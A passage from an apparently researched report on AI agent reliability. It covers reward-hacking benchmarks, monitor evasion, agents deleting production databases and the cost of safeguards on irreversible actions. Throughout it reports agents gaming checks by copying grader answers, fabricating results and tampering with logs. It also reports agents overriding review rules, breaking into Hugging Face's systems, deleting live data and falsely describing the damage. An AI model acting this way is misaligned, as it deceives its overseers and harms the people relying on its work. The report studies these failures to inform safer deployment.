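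Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but much of it looks like unfinished work that the visible tests missed. A developer who reads only the test report can't tell the difference and will misjudge the software either way.

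*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counted exploits more directly, by logging every command and file access. It tested 13 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5, on chains of data-processing and programming tasks. Each task had an honest solution, but the environment also contained shortcuts like those that public benchmarks often leave open. When OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, it came across a file with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures for a model it had never trained and submitted them with an empty model file.

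Exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They rose sharply on chains of five steps, the shortest ones to include a step the agent can't check for itself. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, every model's rate went up. Claude Opus 4.5's went from 0% to 1.2% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to mean much alone, but the overall pattern is what we'd expect from the table above when c falls and h stays the same.

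Some 2026 tests have produced far higher rates. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, covered February and March in its Frontier Risk Report. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its task attempts in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It tried elaborate ways of extracting the grading rubric from the testing software. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), whose tasks contain planted shortcuts, 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents counted as reward hacking. The gap between these figures and Thaman's probably has as much to do with how easy the shortcuts were to find as with the models.

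Rates from real work are therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent's report. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions, some from Transluce's own use and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against two detailed rubrics. One covered overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other covered monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review or test without the user's permission. While refining the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every verdict of "severe", a label they reserved for flagrant behaviour or serious consequences.

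Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one session, a project's main branch required an approving review and a passing check before accepting changes. The agent removed both requirements, merged its own unreviewed code and then restored the requirements. In another, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each question and recorded them all as the user's decisions.

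One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit review rules. But many sessions have no review process to evade, so the rate must be higher than 1.9% among sessions that do have one. Transluce also warns against using the data to compare models, since people used different models for different work.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

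The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models exploit flawed checks more. The gap between judge and human graders was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench. But McKee-Reid and colleagues found that more capable models discovered the dishonest strategy sooner and more often. Rogero lists further results on both sides. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hack more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. On METR's suite of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested there, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

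Treating honest ability (c) and the ability to find exploits (h) as separate quantities resolves much of the conflict. A stronger model has a higher c and probably a higher h, so the share of passes that are false, h/(c + h), can rise or fall. A high c improves results on SpecBench, because an agent that builds the system properly also passes the hidden tests. ImpossibleBench uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so c is zero and the result depends only on h.

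Training matters as well. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but the developer then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. Thaman measured exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but cautioned that their later training also differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%, against 3.9% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Buyers will learn more about how often a model cheats by testing it on tasks as hard as those it will do than by looking up its general ability.

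### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a test score. OpenAI (2026) was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one built for internal research, could carry out cyberattacks. To see their full abilities, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left off the safeguards it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the benchmark's solutions, and took them from its production database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

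Three researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research then investigated on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved over one week. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

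The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had set the models a hacking task, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

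### What better checks still miss

Telling an agent not to cheat does little to stop it. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR table for a single task on which the model hacked in 80% of runs, both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt.

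Taking away the opportunity to exploit the check works better. Thaman reran the tasks after protecting the grading files, removing stray metadata and checking each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). These measures block only the exploits that somebody has thought of. The rules used to count the remaining exploits also covered only known patterns, so the true rate may be higher.

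Hidden tests catch the lookup-table compiler but not a copied solution, which passes because it is correct. Rogero cites a Cursor audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a standard coding benchmark, in which another model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known fix. That ruins the benchmark as a measure of skill, though a company that only wants its bug fixed may not mind. If the program feeds hidden test results back into the loop, the tests are no longer hidden, because the agent can aim its next revision at them. Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

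A model acting as an independent judge can notice things that no test covers, such as a missing feature or a misleading summary, but it also makes errors that the loop can exploit. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) considers model judges faithful to what users want but easy for a stronger model to fool, and tests harder to fool but able to cover only a small part of what users want. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 recorded runs on which GPT-5.2, as a judge, detected only 63% of the hacks. Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but in Thaman's data the agent stated no rationale for 28% of the exploits.

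Combining different kinds of evidence has produced some of the best results so far. The Qwen Team used tests along with a judge that filtered out badly specified tasks and a monitor that tracked how the agent reached its answer. The share of benchmark problems that the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team was training a model, so the gains might not fully carry over to a loop that uses an already trained one. The team expects any fixed set of checks to become less effective as models improve.

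Extra evidence helps most when the agent can't write it. Suppose the kitchenware company's agent drafts a reply that wrongly tells the customer the refund has gone through. A judge that sees only the text may well prefer this to an honest reply saying the refund is still pending. The payment record shows which reply is true, as long as it comes from the payment system and not from a log the agent keeps. In some of the sessions Transluce studied, agents filled in execution logs that only independent agents were allowed to edit.

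Limiting the number of rounds makes the loop less likely to hit a flaw in the check, often with little loss of quality. In the essay experiment, human scores on everything except grammar either stopped improving after the first revision or got worse towards the end. In SpecBench, longer searches did not close the gap, and the worst cases became more severe in several settings. But a limit reduces only the number of false passes, not their share. In the table above, half of the passes on hard tasks are false after both five and fifty rounds.

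Human review is too slow to cover everything an agent produces, but people can estimate the share of passes that are false by checking a random sample of them. If an employee checks 50 passes against the original requests and the company's records and finds no false ones, the true share is probably below about 6%.

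## Why does a mistake cost more when the loop can write?

An agent loop tries something, observes the result and corrects it. This relies on the program being able to discard a bad attempt. If a coding agent's edit fails a test in a sandbox, the agent edits the file again, and the failed version has cost a few cents. If a support agent refunds $380 instead of $38, the next lookup may reveal the mistake, but the money has already left the account. The agent can try again, but it also has to deal with what its last attempt changed.

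According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a chatbot's mistake is wrong information, which the user can notice and ignore, whereas an agent's mistake changes a system. An early change that nobody can reverse also limits later corrections. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a tax example in *Agentic Data Environments*. An agent that only estimates last quarter's revenue may report a wrong figure, but one that also corrects the accounts and files the return may overwrite earlier filings and submit the wrong figure in a legally binding document.

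### How errors add up over many steps

A common way to estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at the next, and that the agent never recovers, so one wrong step ruins the task. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a hundred-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

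Agents often do better than this calculation implies because feedback lets them recover from mistakes. Suppose the agent still gets 5% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors. Only 0.5% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. The newer models still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

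The philosopher Toby Ord once proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure per unit of task length. Under that model, described in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the curve for a task of length t is:

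success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A constant risk means k = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. Using 0.6 instead of 1 raises the predicted success rate from 0.1% to about 6% on a task ten times as long as h, and lowers it from 93% to 84% on a task a tenth as long as h.

The better results on long tasks don't prove that agents become safer as they go. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk stays constant within each task. In Zhao's experiments, two open models were less accurate on the same early steps when they were asked for twice as many steps in total. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models also make more mistakes once their input contains their own earlier ones, although letting them reason first reduces this effect.

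Agents also miss feedback they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

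### What feedback cannot repair

If nobody can reverse a harmful write, noticing it afterwards doesn't repair it. Let q be the chance that an agent makes such a write during a task. Over N independent tasks, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing irreversible harm on each task, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tasks. A gate, which is a check that runs before the action, reduces this risk. If the gate stops nine in ten harmful writes, the chance per task falls to one in 10,000 and the chance over 1,000 tasks falls to about 10%.

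| Chance of at least one irreversible harmful write | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Gate that stops nine in ten | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The gate lets the company run ten times as many tasks at the same risk, but a busy support desk may get through those tasks in a few months.

Harmful writes may also come in clusters. If an agent misreads the refund policy, it may make the same mistake on every ticket that day. Clustering makes harm-free months more likely but bad months worse. The expected number of harmful writes is N × q whether or not they cluster. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to add up losses over a run. If action t is wrong with probability pₜ and would then cost cₜ, the expected loss is the sum of pₜ × cₜ over all the actions, whether or not the errors are independent. At $5,000 per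 harmful write, the expected loss over 1,000 tasks is $5,000 without the gate and $500 with it.

### What the agent believes and what it has changed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent believes from the state of the world. The agent's beliefs are in the text of its context, so a program can always erase them by cutting the history back to an earlier step. But the program often can't undo the agent's effects on the world.

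Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Cutting the agent's history back to before the mistake would remove the false assumption that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have the wrong name.

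Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by how hard it is to change course afterward. The table shows how these classes would apply to the kitchenware company's support agent if it could also send replies and delete tickets.

| Class | Cost of changing course | Examples from the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | None | Reading a ticket; looking up an order |
| Reversible (an exact inverse exists) | Usually small | Saving a draft that nobody has read or sent; deleting a ticket that the agent can restore in full from a backup |
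| Compensable (a later action makes the result acceptable) | Always something | Emailing a wrong delivery date, then a correction; refunding too much to a customer who agrees to pay it back |
| Irreversible | No acceptable repair | Refunding a customer who keeps the money; deleting a ticket without a backup; emailing one customer's address to another |

`issue_refund` appears in two rows because its class depends partly on what the customer does next. Zhai and colleagues prove that no planning method can avoid the cost of compensation once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it shows that developers can lower that cost only by changing the tools or the sequence of steps. For example, the support agent should look up the customer's order first and issue the refund only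 after it has settled everything else.

The class of a deletion depends on context. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Last night's backup doesn't include a ticket that arrived this morning, so deleting that ticket fails the first condition. A backup that only an administrator can restore fails the second, and Waghmare and Sufi put such cases in an extra class, "hard to recover". Restoring even a complete copy can erase a colleague's later work.

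Classifications also differ on email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible. The content of the email seems a better guide than either rule, since a second email can correct a wrong delivery date but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

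A company therefore can't rely entirely on a published list of safe tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, the ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75. Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

### Paying twice

Even a correct write can cause harm if the agent repeats it. Suppose order 5521 included $90 of pans as well as the $38 teapot, so two $38 refunds would total less than the order and the payment system might accept both. The agent outputs `issue_refund(order=5521, amount=38)`. The payment system sends the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives, and the program adds a timeout error to the history. The agent tries again, which would be the right response in a loop that only reads. This time the confirmation arrives and the agent reports success, but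 the customer has received $76 instead of $38.

A careful agent would check the payment record before trying again. That works if the first request has either failed or gone through, but the request may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models dealt with such faults in a simulated set of business services. Most of the instructions asked the agent to do everything exactly once. When the write had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of cases. (Li's simulated refund tool was safe to repeat by design, so the duplicates came from other writes, such as emails and support tickets.)

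Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If one request has failed and another will take effect in ten minutes, every lookup until then returns the same result for both. An agent that resends a failed request after three minutes will therefore also resend the delayed one, and the payment will go through twice. Waiting longer before checking helps if the agent knows the maximum delay. But when Li varied the delay from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that allowed an hour for the original request still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

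Letting agents look up past writes sometimes made duplicates more common. With a lookup available, the strongest models duplicated around 30% of writes, because they relied on it even though it could not show a request still in transit. Without one, they usually asked a person and duplicated 13%. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so a company would have to find the second payment in its own records.

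The standard remedy is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The caller attaches a unique label to the intended action and sends the same label with every attempt:

```
issue_refund(order=5521, amount=38, key="ticket-8812-teapot")
```

The payment system stores the result under that key. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result without sending more money. The system acts on each key at most once, whether the first request failed, succeeded or arrived late.

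Keys work only under certain conditions. According to *Idempotent requests*, in the payment company Stripe's documentation, Stripe rejects a repeated key if the other details of the request have changed. It may delete a key after 24 hours, and would then treat a repeat as a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to stop retrying after that time and find out what happened to the original request. There is also no common standard yet. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes one for the web, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

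A language model writes each request afresh, so the wording can change when it retries an action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the contents include a reason, and the model first writes "damaged in transit" and then "arrived broken", the two attempts get different keys and the customer gets two refunds. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by computing the key from selected fields, which for a refund could be the ticket and the item. This also protects against a duplicate refund when the agent repeats a request because the program has cut the first one from its history.

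When Li made keys available for every write, the agents attached them in 98% of the runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had either left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. A prompt's wording can also lead a model to change the key. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a spare key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models always reused the valid one. It is probably safer for the surrounding program to store the key and attach it to every attempt. Even then, the key only prevents repetition, so if the agent enters $380 for the teapot, the company still overpays once.

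### The case for write access

Refusing write access has drawbacks too. If the support agent can only read and draft, an employee has to issue every refund, and a customer who writes on Friday evening may wait until Monday. The employee will also sometimes enter the wrong amount or issue the refund twice. A company should therefore compare the net expected loss from letting the agent write with that from the alternative, which is usually having people do the work.

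Ang and colleagues write the trade-off as value = benefits − costs. Benefits build up over many successful tasks, while a single failure, such as a deleted production database, can cause a large loss at once. They argue that people judge automation by its worst case, so better average reliability won't persuade them while a catastrophe remains plausible. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the paper, concludes that agents need guarantees from the systems around them. That demand is sensible when a single loss could bankrupt a company, because good average performance wouldn't save it. But as a general rule, it would also stop most companies from giving employees access to their databases.

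The table below uses invented figures to compare three ways of handling a refund. An ordinary error costs $40 on average and a severe one costs $5,000. The agent makes ordinary errors on 2% of refunds and severe errors on one in 1,000. The employee makes ordinary errors on 0.5% and severe errors on one in 100,000. The gate stops nine in ten severe errors but no ordinary ones.

| Expected cost per refund | Employee issues it | Agent, no gate | Agent with gate |
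|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, model and gate | $3.00 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Ordinary errors | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Severe errors | $0.05 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | $3.25 | $5.90 | $1.60 |

The agent makes four times as many ordinary errors as the employee, but those errors hardly affect the outcome. Severe errors make the agent the most expensive option unless it has a gate, which brings its cost down to half the employee's. But if a severe error cost more than about $23,000, the employee would be cheaper than even the gated agent.

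A company can also have people review only some of the agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost per action when a share a goes unreviewed. With r for the price of a review, h for the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β for how strongly unreviewed errors spread, the cost is:

(1 − a) · r + a · h · (1 + β · a)

If h is less than r, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (r − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5, a company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when h is 30% of r, but only 8% when h is 80% of r. If h is greater than r, it should review everything. The value of β is only illustrative, but the formula shows why a company might still review some actions even when a typical mistake costs less than a review.

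Checks prevent more harm when they go to the actions with the highest expected loss. Zhang and colleagues simulated runs of 20 actions with a fixed computing budget for checks. When the checks went to the actions most likely to be wrong, 14.75% of runs still had a harmful side effect. Ranking actions by the probability of a mistake times its consequence lowered that to 5.82%, but also sent more actions to a person for approval. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check worked, so the result supports the ranking but doesn't predict the harm rate in a real company.

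To make the comparison for its own agent, a company needs to know what each task is worth, how often the agent and its employees make each type of error on the same work, and how much those errors cost by the time somebody notices them. It also needs to know what share of harmful writes a gate stops, how much the gate costs, and how long it delays the work.

Few of these figures are publicly available. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally labelled a much higher share of available tools irreversible, 21% of 536. The gap is presumably due in part to agents mostly reading files and making small edits. Anthropic's figure measures how often agents take irreversible actions, not how often those actions are wrong. About 73% of the calls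 also appeared to have a person involved in some way, so even a good safety record for these agents wouldn't show what happens when no person is involved. Claude made all these classifications, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

The rate of severe errors matters most in the refund example and is the hardest to measure. Benchmarks are little help in estimating such low error rates. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task they predict agents can complete with 99% reliability. A company needs about 3,000 independent trial tasks without a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. It can run many of these in staging, provided that the test tickets are as varied and awkward as those from customers.

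## What damage have agents with write access done?

Few companies publish how often their agents make severe errors, but some owners have described individual incidents in detail. In three widely reported cases, a coding agent deleted an organisation's production database: SaaStr's in July 2025, DataTalks.Club's, which its owner described in 2026, and PocketOS's in April 2026. None of these cases involved an attacker. In each, the agent could access live data, and nothing stopped the command that deleted it.

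### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service that lets people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a professional network. The agent could run commands on the project's database. According to SaaStr, nobody there had realised that development work and the live app shared that database.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live data, which Dhaka Stream reported as records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one.

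The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and could not undo the change. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

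Masad publicly confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted production data. The number of warnings and the reason for the deletion come from SaaStr's account. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing, which would mean it mistook a live database for an empty or broken one. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists invented test results and fake data, but only as reported. The evidence that development and production shared a database is stronger, because Replit acted on the problem. According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating the two databases automatically, improved its rollback, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

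A later experiment tested whether the shared database could have caused the loss. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe ROGUE-AI, a project that rebuilt reported incidents offline with invented data. To recreate the Replit incident, they gave agents a bug to fix during a code freeze. The codebase's tests wiped and recreated a table in the production database, while the tests in an otherwise identical control version used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

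That supports the shared database as a cause, but the researchers had to fill in the steps that led to the deletion. In their version, the agent runs the tests to check a fix, which is more innocent than what SaaStr describes. The researchers also ran two complete products, Codex and Claude Code, three times each. Both asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing. But the models behind them had deleted the data in only one of six sessions in the researchers' simpler agent loop, so the products may not be the reason nothing was deleted.

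### DataTalks.Club

The second deletion involved Terraform, a program that sets up and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the servers, databases and other resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. If the file is out of date or belongs to the wrong project, the command can delete resources that nobody meant to delete.

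Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` with an old state file and removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Wang and colleagues classify the cause as a wrong target, so the mistaken belief was about what the command would delete. The agent's cloud access was broad enough to remove the whole site. Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes", but a single option turns off this confirmation, and an agent can also type "yes" itself. Stopping the deletion would have required a person to read the list, or a setting in the cloud account that blocked deletion of the database.

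The owner, Alexey Grigorev, titled his account "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS" (AWS is Amazon's cloud service). In the title he blames himself rather than the agent and mentions the accident's lasting cost.

Wang and colleagues built a cloud-operations version of the incident but could not get any model to repeat the deletion. They think the likely reason is missing context, because public reports of such deletions give the harmful command but little of the conversation before it. An agent that has spent an hour creating and removing resources may be much more likely to run `terraform destroy` than one that has just started.

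### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026 while working on a task in staging. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

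The agent had run into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the company's whole account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the volume holding the production data.

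Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same description of the token and the request. It adds that the missing safeguard was a delay. Railway waited 48 hours before deleting a volume when a person requested it on the website, but carried out a program's request immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token to particular operations or environments, but Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to one workspace or one project already existed. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. PocketOS could therefore have used a narrower token, although Crane evidently didn't know this.

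They also differ on the backups, where the later account corrects the earlier one. When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, he believed that the volume's backups were gone too and that the newest surviving copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the request had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate copies off site in case of disaster. On 27 April, Crane passed on a message from Railway's chief executive that the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* that the recovery was "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says that it was in full.

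Some published summaries are out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure appears to come from Crane's post, where it is the time between the deletion and the writing of the post. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover the rest.

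The recovery didn't undo all the damage. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept charging them.

### How far to trust an agent's explanation

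Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession". When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether production used the same volume. It then listed the rules it had broken.

The explanation fits the known facts, but the model wrote it after the deletion, from a conversation history that included the deletion and an angry question about it. Because a model has no memory of earlier calls, it would have produced a fluent explanation whether or not that guess played any part in the deletion. Railway can confirm from its records which volume the agent deleted, but not what the agent took the volume to be.

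Agents often fail to report the harm they cause, or deny it. In ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents, agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and agents using GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 18 of 49. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where a report showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, for example by inventing recovery steps. In the Replit case, a user who relied on the agent's explanation would have lost data, so the first place to look after an accident is the provider's logs and backups.

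### Later and disputed cases

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere, after a production company gave it access to a server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed the claim that hundreds of days of work were permanently lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026) treated the claim as disputed the same day.

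Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survives, and editors are cutting the season again for 2027. TV4 investigated its own programme, so its finding is not independent, but it outweighs a report from anonymous sources, and the case should not be counted as an agent accident.

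The cause of the damage is sometimes disputed. News reports blamed an outage at Amazon Web Services on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which they said had deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon denied that the AI was responsible and blamed misconfigured access controls. The agent and the access controls could both have contributed, since an agent can delete an environment only if somebody has given it access.

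In February 2026, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger far more tokens than it should have, apparently because it got the unit wrong. News reports variously valued the transfer at $250,000 to $442,000.

One user filed a bug report saying that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, had deleted documents while reorganising them on a computer that stored its files in iCloud. To save space, such a computer may keep only an empty placeholder for each file. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this situation, Codex and Claude Code made the same mistake in all six sessions, and neither lost any files in the control version. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not make the mistake. This experiment gives us better evidence for how the accident happened than we have for the far more famous one at DataTalks.Club.

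In another case, a user told an assistant built with the open-source program OpenClaw only to suggest which emails to delete. During a long run, the program condensed the conversation to make room and dropped that instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. Condensing a conversation, as Codex also does, can therefore remove a user's restrictions.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during its own cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it.

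The models' instructions led them to believe that their surroundings were not real, and the testers wrongly thought the environment was isolated. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own models, although the facts it disclosed are unflattering. As in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the models had been set hacking tasks, so these cases are little guide to how an agent would behave on a support desk. They do show that an instruction such as "this is only a test" can make an agent less careful when the test environment fails.

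### What the catalogues contain

Researchers have collected hundreds of such reports. The largest collection cited here is in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). The registry and the two studies already mentioned each count something different.

| | ROGUE-AI | Filesystem study | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2025 to October 2026 | February 2024 to March 2026 | 2022 to September 2026 |
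| Unit | An event in which an action the agent chose caused harm or served an attacker | A public report of an agent misusing files | A public disclosure about an agent, including tests and security flaws |
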